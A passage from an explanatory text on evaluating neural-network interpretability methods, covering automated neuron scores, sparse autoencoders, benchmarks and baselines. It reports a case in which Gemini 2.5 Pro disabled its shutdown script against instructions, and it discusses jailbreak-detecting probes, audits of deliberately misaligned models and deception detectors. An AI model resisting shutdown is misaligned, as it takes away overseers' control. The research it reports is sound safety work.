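Successful prediction is enough to support the claim that part of a network responds to something, because the claim is only that such predictions succeed. Someone who can predict which new photographs will activate a neuron has shown what it responds to, at least among photographs of that kind. The same is true of the claim that activations contain certain information, provided that the probe used to predict it beats suitable controls on new data.

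A successful intervention supports only some causal claims. It shows that changing a part of the model changes its behaviour on the inputs tested, which may be all an engineer needs to correct a wrong fact. It does not show that the model relies on that part when nobody intervenes. The edits that Hase's group studied and the patch through h₁ + h₂ both changed behaviour without showing this reliance.

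The reply does not work when the claim is that an explanation of a network's inner workings is complete. All 45,543 explanations of the XOR network predict its answers perfectly, but they assign different roles to its neurons and so imply different results from removing one. Pragmatists can answer that they never needed a complete explanation. Joshi and colleagues reply that practical success carries over to new conditions only if it has ruled out explanations that would work in the old conditions but fail in the new ones. They cite probes that were built on sparse-autoencoder features and failed when the data changed.

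## Automated scores for how interpretable a neuron or feature is

Successful predictions can show what a neuron responds to, but people can't make them for every neuron in a large network. Zimmermann and his colleagues needed more than 1,900 people to study 767 neurons, and GPT-2 XL has 307,200 in its MLP layers alone. Researchers who wanted to cover a whole network looked for a score that a computer could calculate for every neuron. Such a score removes the suspicion that an author has picked the best picture, but it still depends on someone's choice of data, threshold and judge. Those choices are easy to overlook when the result is a number.

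### Overlap with labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) devised an early score of this kind for image classifiers. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as lamps. Most labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept.

A neuron in these classifiers has a separate activation at each position in an image. For every neuron, Bau and his colleagues found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with the labelled regions for each concept, adding up the areas over many images:

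overlap = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them

A neuron counted as a detector if its overlap with some concept was above 0.04, and it received the label of the concept with the highest overlap.

That threshold is low. If the neuron's regions and the concept's regions cover equal areas, an overlap of about 8% of each area is enough. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the score is better evidence for comparing networks than for calling a particular neuron a lamp detector. Keeping only the best label also hides polysemantic neurons, and the 0.5% rule excludes moderate activations. A neuron that responds clearly to something missing from Broden still scores badly.

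To check the labels, the researchers showed online raters 15 image patches that strongly activated a neuron and asked whether the label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden had few suitable names for simple patterns. Both comparisons left out neurons for which raters had rejected the human label, about a quarter of those in the last layer.

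In their most informative experiment, a control, they used a random rotation to replace the 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer with 256 mixtures of those neurons. The rotation loses no information, because a matching change to the next layer would leave the network's output exactly the same. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that single neurons were no more meaningful than random combinations, and the drop was good evidence that this was wrong for that layer.

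The comparisons between networks are harder to interpret because the number of concepts detected depends partly on how many neurons a layer has. Newer designs had detectors for more concepts, but so did an older design after the researchers tripled the width of its last convolutional layer. When Zimmermann and his colleagues later asked people to predict activations, newer designs had no advantage.

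### Top examples from four collections of text

Researchers who studied language models had no equivalent of labelled pixels, and often just read the sentences that activated a neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this with neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

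To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections of text, though a single collection would have made the results look like strong evidence that neurons have meanings.

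Random directions through the activations did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are often close together and resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the furthest sentences in one collection have little in common with the furthest in another.

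This seems to contradict the rotation experiment in *Network Dissection*, but the studies tested different things. Annotators in the BERT study could name any pattern they noticed, while *Network Dissection* required overlap with a concept on a fixed list. The BERT "neurons" were also single coordinates of the residual stream, where there is less reason to expect each coordinate to have its own meaning than in an MLP layer. Bolukbasi and his colleagues advise testing an interpretation on several collections of text.

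### Explanations that a language model writes and marks

By 2023, language models were good enough to do the reading. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL in three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text with the neuron's activation for each token and writes a short explanation, such as "words for banks".
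2. GPT-4 sees only the explanation and some text, and estimates the activation for each token. Bills and colleagues call this simulating the neuron.
3. A program compares the estimates with the real activations. The score depends on their correlation.

Suppose a neuron's real activations for "the bank by the river" are 0, 10, 0, 0 and 2. Given the explanation "words for banks", GPT-4 might estimate 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between the two sets is 0.98, even though the explanation misses the response to "river". An explanation can therefore leave out a neuron's weaker responses and still score almost as high, at least when the text includes strong ones.

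OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in the model. Just over 1,000 of them had a score of 0.8 or higher. In an announcement reposted by AI Singapore (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

A neuron can score low because it has no simple meaning, because GPT-4 missed its meaning, or because GPT-4 found the meaning but simulated the neuron badly. The score alone does not distinguish these causes. OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, and that scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations after thinking of possible counterexamples. The neurons had not changed, so these gains came from better explanations. But scores also rose for models with different activation functions, so the network itself caused part of the difficulty.

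High scores were also unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put GPT-4's explanations through two stricter tests. The researchers first checked whether the neuron was active for all texts that refer to the concept and for no others. They also intervened on the neuron to check whether it carried the concept's effect on the model's output. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second.

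### Sparse autoencoders and the blind rater

Many researchers blamed the neurons for the low scores. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, no description of a single neuron can be both short and accurate. A sparse autoencoder offers a different list of units to describe. It takes the activations of a layer, x, and computes a much longer list of numbers, z, most of them 0. Each entry in z has its own direction, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions in proportion to the entries. Training adjusts it to minimise

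(squared difference between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the entries in z)

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps most entries at 0 by adding a penalty. Researchers usually call the entries features, although some prefer "latents", a word that leaves open whether the original network represents them.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and his colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model and obtained more than 4,000 features. One of the researchers rated a sample of neurons and features without knowing which were which. The rater proposed an explanation for each one and gave it up to 14 points, based on confidence in the explanation, how well it fitted the text that activated the unit and the words the unit made more likely, and how specific it was. The median neuron scored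 0 because the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

The difference is large, and the test was better than reading only top examples because it included weak activations. But it relied on one rater, who was also an author. The rating also measures how well a person can describe a unit. The sparsity penalty makes each feature active in few contexts, which probably makes the feature easier to describe even if the network doesn't use it.

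### The Golden Gate Bridge

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model far more complex than a one-layer model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

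The researchers then steered the model by fixing this feature at ten times its highest normal activation. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a steered version, "Golden Gate Claude", which brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject.

Templeton's group had labelled the feature by what activated it, and the label correctly predicted how the feature would affect the output. That is evidence for the label, and the photographs add to it because they are a kind of input the autoencoder had never seen. But setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum puts the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. Like the successful edits that Hase's group studied, the demonstration shows that people can use a direction to change the model, but it shows little about what the model does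 with that direction at ordinary strengths. The researchers also chose this feature, one of 34 million, because it worked so clearly.

### A different list from every autoencoder

*Towards Monosemanticity* raised the possibility that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's "true features". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They measured the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

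Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 in an autoencoder half the size, including one that was active for the phrase "make sure". In an earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask put the share of new features at about 35% and called the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary. They checked the threshold by adding the features to the smaller autoencoder one at a time. Of the 657 features, 628 made its reconstruction more accurate, so most of them contained information that the smaller autoencoder had missed.

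A small autoencoder is therefore incomplete, while a large one can combine features that the network keeps separate. Suppose a network represents colours and shapes with perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with separate features for "blue" and "square" needs an activation of 1 for each to reconstruct a blue square, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature that points halfway between the two directions needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the combined feature if there is room for it, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

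Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and had it choose the feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the first autoencoder's directions.

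Even two autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. The overlap depends on the design, and autoencoders trained with the penalty described above were more consistent. Leask's group, who used that penalty on a smaller model, found matches for 94% of features.

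Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that change from run to run each contribute little to the reconstruction, and they fall within regions of the activation space that do reappear. For example, two runs can produce the same plane but different axes within it. A researcher could then rely on the plane but not on the names given to the axes. An interpretability score would not reveal this problem, because each run's features may be easy to describe.

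### Readable features from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in much the same way that Adebayo's group had tested saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on versions of those models with random weights, then had a Llama model explain 100 features from each. Given each explanation and texts with some tokens marked, the Llama model then judged whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

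In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, consistent with the earlier *Towards Monosemanticity*, where scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model new random numbers for every token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time, and scores fell almost to chance.

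The contrast suggests why random models score so well. They give every word a consistent pattern of activations, as the random copies of BERT did in the dead salmon study, and an autoencoder can find a feature for the word. The explanation "active for the word 'river'" scores highly on this measure, even if the network has never been trained. Heap and his colleagues also counted how many different tokens activated each feature, and found an effect of training that the interpretability score did not capture. In random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models the features of later layers responded to a wider range.

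### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They gave each of 3,200 features a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations in which about 20 features were present at a time. They then trained four popular autoencoder designs, configuring each with the correct total number of features and the expected number present at once.

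When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%. They found almost only the common ones. This is less surprising given how Korznikov's group generated the data. The most common 8% of features account for more than half of all the activity, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variation without finding the rest. The rarest features appear in only about three of every million examples.

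Rarity cannot be the whole reason, however. When the researchers made all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other three autoencoders recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variation. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

Nobody knows the right features for real activations, so the researchers deliberately handicapped some autoencoders and compared them with normal ones. The table gives approximate results for one design on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The interpretability score is the share of texts for which a language model, given the explanation, correctly predicted whether the feature was active. The editing score measures whether swapping features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing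 others, such as its language.

| Autoencoder | Interpretability | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay close to random starting values | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Directions stay fixed at random values | – | 0.57–0.62 |

The near-tie in the first two rows is less damaging than it looks, because directions kept "close" to where they started could still change a lot. "Close" means a similarity of at least 0.8 to the starting direction, which allows a learned part of up to 0.6 at right angles to it. That is large in Gemma's activation space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Editing was clearly worse when the directions could not move at all, though even then the autoencoder could learn when to activate each feature.

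Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict on autoencoders, and the evidence supports no more than that. Clearly beating the handicapped versions would be better evidence for a new design than a score of 0.90 alone.

### Do readable features steer better?

The Golden Gate demonstration encouraged the belief that features people can interpret are also good for controlling a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models to test this. They scored interpretability by having a language model explain features and predict where they were active. For steering, another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean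 of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. An answer could therefore get a 2 for expressing the concept and still score 0 overall because it ignored the instruction.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among autoencoders with the fewest active features and disappeared among those with many. Steering only with features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next word improved performance by about half over the best earlier way of choosing features, but the correlation with interpretability then fell to about zero.

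These scores are averages for whole autoencoders, so they do not show whether an interpretable feature steers better than an obscure one from the same autoencoder. The link is probably weak, because the interpretability score depends on which texts activate a feature, while steering depends on what the feature adds to the output. The two can differ widely, as they did for Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron.

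## Benchmarks with known answers and comparisons with simple methods

A high interpretability score is weak evidence that a network uses a feature or that the feature is useful for steering. Researchers have tried two harder kinds of test. Some built networks whose workings they already knew and checked whether a method could recover those workings. Others applied interpretability tools to practical tasks and compared the results with those of simpler methods.

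### Networks with a planted circuit

Circuits found by hand, such as those Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC, are probably incomplete. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, avoids this problem. The user writes a short program, such as one that counts how often each token appears in a text, and Tracr calculates the weights of a network that carries it out. The network isn't trained, so the user knows what every part does.

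Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is a collection of trained networks that also have known circuits. During training, the researchers swap activations between runs, much as Geiger's group did to test explanations. They penalise the network when a swap does not have the effect it should have under the planned circuit, or when a part outside the circuit affects the output.

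When the circuit is known, a researcher can score a method that gives every connection an importance score by calculating how often a connection from the circuit scores higher than one outside it, counting ties as half. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5 on average. In the plus-sign network, for example, P has incoming connections from V, H and C, and only those from V and H belong to the circuit. If the researcher starts with a plus sign and replaces each connection's value, one at a time, with its value from an empty grid, the output changes for V and H but not for C, so the method gets 1. If the researcher starts with the empty grid and restores one connection at a time, the output never changes, because P needs both V and H. All three connections tie, so the method gets 0.5.

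Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, trained a network with a planted circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. They also ran the methods on four ordinary language models, whose true circuits nobody knows. For these they measured

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness measures how much of the whole model's logit difference a circuit reproduces, on a scale where the model with every part overwritten scores 0 and the whole model scores 1. The score depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows, so Mueller and his colleagues measured faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculated the average gap between faithfulness and 1. If faithfulness rose steadily from 0 to 1 as the circuit grew to half the model, and then stayed at 1, the average gap would be 0.25.

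They also reported the average faithfulness, which can favour a different circuit. Leaving out the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, can push faithfulness above 1, and this widens the gap but also raises the average. The gap suits researchers who want to explain everything the model does, while the average suits those who want to find the parts that support the right answer.

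The table shows results for the sentences about Mary and John.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Gap in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Gap in Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
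| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the logit difference, instead of carrying out the patch. It is much faster than real patching, but people expected it to be less accurate. Real patching had the smallest gap in GPT-2 small but did badly on the other two networks. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for real patching, because it is so slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. The plus-sign network has this second problem when the researcher starts with an empty grid.

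One objection to planted circuits is that learned ones may look different. Researchers choose a circuit that people can understand and, in InterpBench, train the rest of the network not to interfere. They would probably not have thought to plant backup and negative name movers before Wang's group found them in GPT-2 small. The results give this objection some support. Information flow routes, a method that compares the output of one part with the input of another and makes no interventions, did almost as well as attribution patching on the planted circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, its gap was 0.83, worse than the 0.74 for random scores.

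Part of the disagreement may be because the gap depends only on how well the chosen connections reproduce a model's behaviour, not on whether the model uses them. Failure on a planted circuit is still strong evidence against a method, since the circuit is known and usually simple, but success is weaker evidence that the method will work on a network nobody designed.

### Looking for a carried one

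Mueller and colleagues also compared methods for finding where a model represents a single variable. One hypothesis was that models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one, as children learn to. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If an experimenter copies only the carry's value from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A method's score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

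They applied the same test to school science questions, where the variable was the position of the right option in the list. These are the scores at each method's best layer:

| Method | Position of the answer, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with DAS | 88% | 35% | 65% |
| Selected coordinates of the residual stream | 80% | 43% | 58% |
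| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 70% | 44% | 55% |

Mueller and his colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than neurons. They use "neurons" to mean single coordinates of a model's internal state, here the residual stream, so the result does not concern the MLP neurons that Cammarata's group studied. The comparison is otherwise fair, because the researchers used the same training procedure to select coordinates and features. DAS had an advantage over both because it could build new directions to suit the test.

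The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret because the methods may have missed it, or Gemma may add numbers in some other way. A planted circuit would show which explanation is correct, but for Gemma the "right answer" is only the researchers' hypothesis.

Mueller and colleagues set up public leaderboards and kept some test data private so that entrants could not tune their methods to it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later round, entrants improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and by filtering out parts whose effect was unstable. It also reports that methods using non-linear functions to locate variables improved substantially on earlier ones. The gain from non-linear functions needs a control, because a flexible enough function might make almost any variable appear to be present, as the more powerful probes did with Hewitt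 and Liang's random tags.

### Testing autoencoders on practical tasks

SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures, including practical ones such as removing a chosen piece of knowledge from a model. They tested more than 200 autoencoders and found that those with better scores on the usual measures did not reliably perform better in practice. But SAEBench mainly compares autoencoders with one another, so a design can rank first and still perform worse than a much simpler method.

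AxBench, which researchers at Stanford University published the same year, compares autoencoders with other methods on two tasks. Autoencoders were not competitive on either. The first task was to make Gemma 2 models bring a concept into their answers while still following the user's instructions fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training of the model. The second task was to detect whether a text contains a concept. One of the best methods used a direction calculated by subtracting the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

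*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest comparison. It covers 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, the researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token. The baselines were five standard methods, from logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, to a small neural network. The autoencoder probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the yes and no examples.

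Someone who tries many autoencoders and reports the best result will sometimes beat a baseline by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task on validation data and only then measured it on new data. They compared the results with and without autoencoder probes among the available methods. With plenty of balanced training data, an autoencoder probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes made the average result on new data slightly worse.

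The researchers expected autoencoders to help most in difficult conditions, where a probe limited to a few meaningful features might be harder to mislead. They tested this by reducing the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, and corrupting up to half of the labels. Autoencoders gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, autoencoders often did worse than logistic regression.

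In one of those eight tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single readable feature scored 0.99 in English, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature was not active for the French phrase at all, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for the texts it was based on.

### How a weak baseline can mislead

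Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a biology-related task. Kantamneni and colleagues offer two possible reasons why their results differ from Anthropic's. One is that Anthropic used a single dataset, which might have been one of the few where autoencoder probes do better. The other is how each probe combined information from a whole text.

Anthropic's autoencoder probe used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. The baseline probe did the same with each coordinate of the activations, which works badly because a single coordinate usually has no meaning. When Kantamneni's group gave autoencoder probes the whole text and the baseline only the last token, the autoencoders' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baseline the whole text and a better way to combine tokens, so most of the apparent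 improvement had come from using more of the text.

In the researchers' own work, one autoencoder feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it disagreed with many labels in a well-known dataset. Reading those sentences suggested that the feature was right, and a vote among three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. This also looked like a success for autoencoders until the researchers found that logistic regression exposed the same errors. The feature was still clearly more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

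Kantamneni and colleagues do not treat their results as a case against autoencoders in general, because even a perfect list of a model's features might help only a little with probing. More work on the autoencoder probes might have improved them, but they argue that baselines deserve equal effort.

### Harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to safety work. They wanted a probe that could detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, even those disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's refusals. They reasoned that a probe using a few meaningful features would learn the idea of harm, while an ordinary linear probe might learn accidental details of the training prompts.

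They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources with different jailbreaks. Some prompts in both sets looked harmful but were not. In training, for example, the user might quote a dangerous request and ask only for its word count. In the test, the user might ask for the quoted text in capital letters.

The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the autoencoder probe did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded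 relevant information.

The autoencoder also helped in a way that these comparisons don't measure. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before comparing the probes, so the linear probe also benefited from what they had learned using the autoencoder. They think they might have found the flaws without it, given more time.

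### What the defeat says about autoencoders

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, accepted the results but disputed what they showed. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if an autoencoder had divided the model's activations perfectly. He also argued that a linear probe is not really an interpretability method when it is used only as a classifier and nobody studies its direction. If such a probe outperformed an interpretability method of any kind, that would suggest the task did not need interpretability.

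A member of DeepMind's team replied that the decision to do less work on autoencoders rested on several failures, not just this one. He added that a small gap would not have worried him, but a large one suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept. Another commenter thought the model's concept might differ slightly from the one the researchers had labeled. In that case, a feature could represent the model's concept faithfully and still predict the labels poorly. Checking whether a feature predicts the model's own refusals would be a fairer test of whether it describes the model.

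That last objection is persuasive if the question is whether autoencoders describe the network. It is weaker for someone choosing a safety monitor, who needs to detect harmful requests by a human standard. DeepMind's result is strong evidence about which monitor to choose for this model and task, but only suggestive evidence about whether autoencoders describe the network.

Marks would prefer tests in which a person reads the features and removes those that a classifier should not use. He had helped develop such a method to stop a classifier from inferring people's professions from their gender, without any data that separated the two. He acknowledged that this success became less impressive when deleting gendered words was later found to work well on the same task.

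### DeepMind's pragmatic policy

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, largely trying to reduce their reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be for them to be useful. By December 2025, the team had turned this experience into a general policy. Under this policy, a project begins with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, which the team calls a North Star. Since researchers can rarely study that goal directly, they choose a proxy task that they can measure on current models and where success would count as progress toward the goal.

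The team then starts with the easiest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or steering, and develops a new method only if these fall short. The team also encourages exploration, but recommends stopping after about two weeks to check whether the exploration has produced anything that works on some task.

One of the team's examples required no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems, and its instructions warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion between the instructions to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This test was useful and took little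 effort, but it does not fully establish that confusion was the cause, because a model that prioritized finishing its task until clearly overruled might behave in the same way.

Critics of such policies often cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve their scores on it. The team itself warns that a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss a model that deceives more subtly. The team proposes to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal, and to change the task when that happens. This still requires judgement, because the goal usually concerns future models that nobody can yet test.

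Another objection is that major discoveries often come from curiosity, with no application in mind. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them, and considering only plans likely to work within ten years. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but says its own members disagree about how many. It believes the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, because researchers enjoy it.

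Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic takes a position between the two. Its members explore a puzzling behaviour freely and find practical tasks useful mainly for checking the result. The field's history does not clearly support either side. Researchers worked on autoencoders for more than a year before anyone compared them widely with simple baselines, and an earlier comparison would have saved effort. But Nanda's explanation of how a network does modular addition, which is among the best supported in the field, came from an artificial task with no practical use.

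### Newer results against baselines

The Anthropic Fellows study of neurons from November 2026 takes much the same approach as DeepMind's policy. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text and as steering directions, without using labelled examples or training anything. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and their contributions to the output.

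These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons are therefore most useful for detection when there are no labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, which matters because the neurons are already in the model, while an autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train.

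Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a model before and after further training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had added. They applied the same comparison to "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead.

A more elaborate method has also beaten baselines. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They then gave the descriptions to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with the descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the misaligned model's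 training data.

The new task suits interpretability better than the probing in the negative autoencoder study, which Kantamneni had co-led. An auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model cannot collect labelled examples of the problem, and so cannot train a linear probe to detect it. The benchmark supports using the descriptions to find leads, but it does not show that each description is true, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward honest explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

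### A proposal to audit the experiments

Benchmarks cannot settle every dispute, because many explanations concern behaviour that has no planted answer or useful task to test them against. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) begins with such a case. Two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a small network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

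Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post failed replications, small counterexamples and criticisms too short for a paper. Useful advice from these discussions would become guidelines for auditors. Early examples of these guidelines include running a method on a random network, reporting results on randomly chosen cases as well as favourable ones, and following a successful probe with an intervention. An auditor would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, so that if one of these failed, people could see which later claims were in doubt.

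The proposal has precedents, such as biologists' agreement on the minimum details that a paper must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. But interpretability researchers still disagree about what good practice is, and several widely used controls have turned out to have flaws. Lan and his colleagues therefore want guidelines that anyone can challenge and revise, and they warn that passing a checklist could give a false impression of rigour. They concede that the platform would be of little use unless many researchers took part. They have not yet shown that such audits catch errors that ordinary peer review misses.

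## Which evidence persuaded which audiences

Interpretability researchers disagree about good practice partly because they learned it in different places. Some came through academic conferences, others through online forums or company teams, and each group had its own reviewers and idea of a convincing result. Lan and colleagues note that much criticism of published work still appears in chat servers and social media threads, where other researchers may never find it. Because the criticism is scattered, it is hard to trace who changed their mind and why, and most of the evidence is what participants have written about themselves.

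In 2020 Olah's group wrote that people trained in deep learning tended to want a benchmark for scoring interpretability methods, while those who studied human–computer interaction tended to want experiments on users. The group proposed natural science as a third model, in which researchers investigate a network much as biologists investigate an organism.

### Distill's reviewers and readers

That proposal appeared in the journal Distill, which launched in 2017 and put unusual weight on presentation. Distill gave its reviewers a worksheet with eleven scores from 1 to 5. Five covered communication, including writing style and diagrams, five covered scientific correctness, and one covered the significance of the work. Articles therefore scored higher for good diagrams, but also for being frank about their limitations and for reporting results that others could easily replicate.

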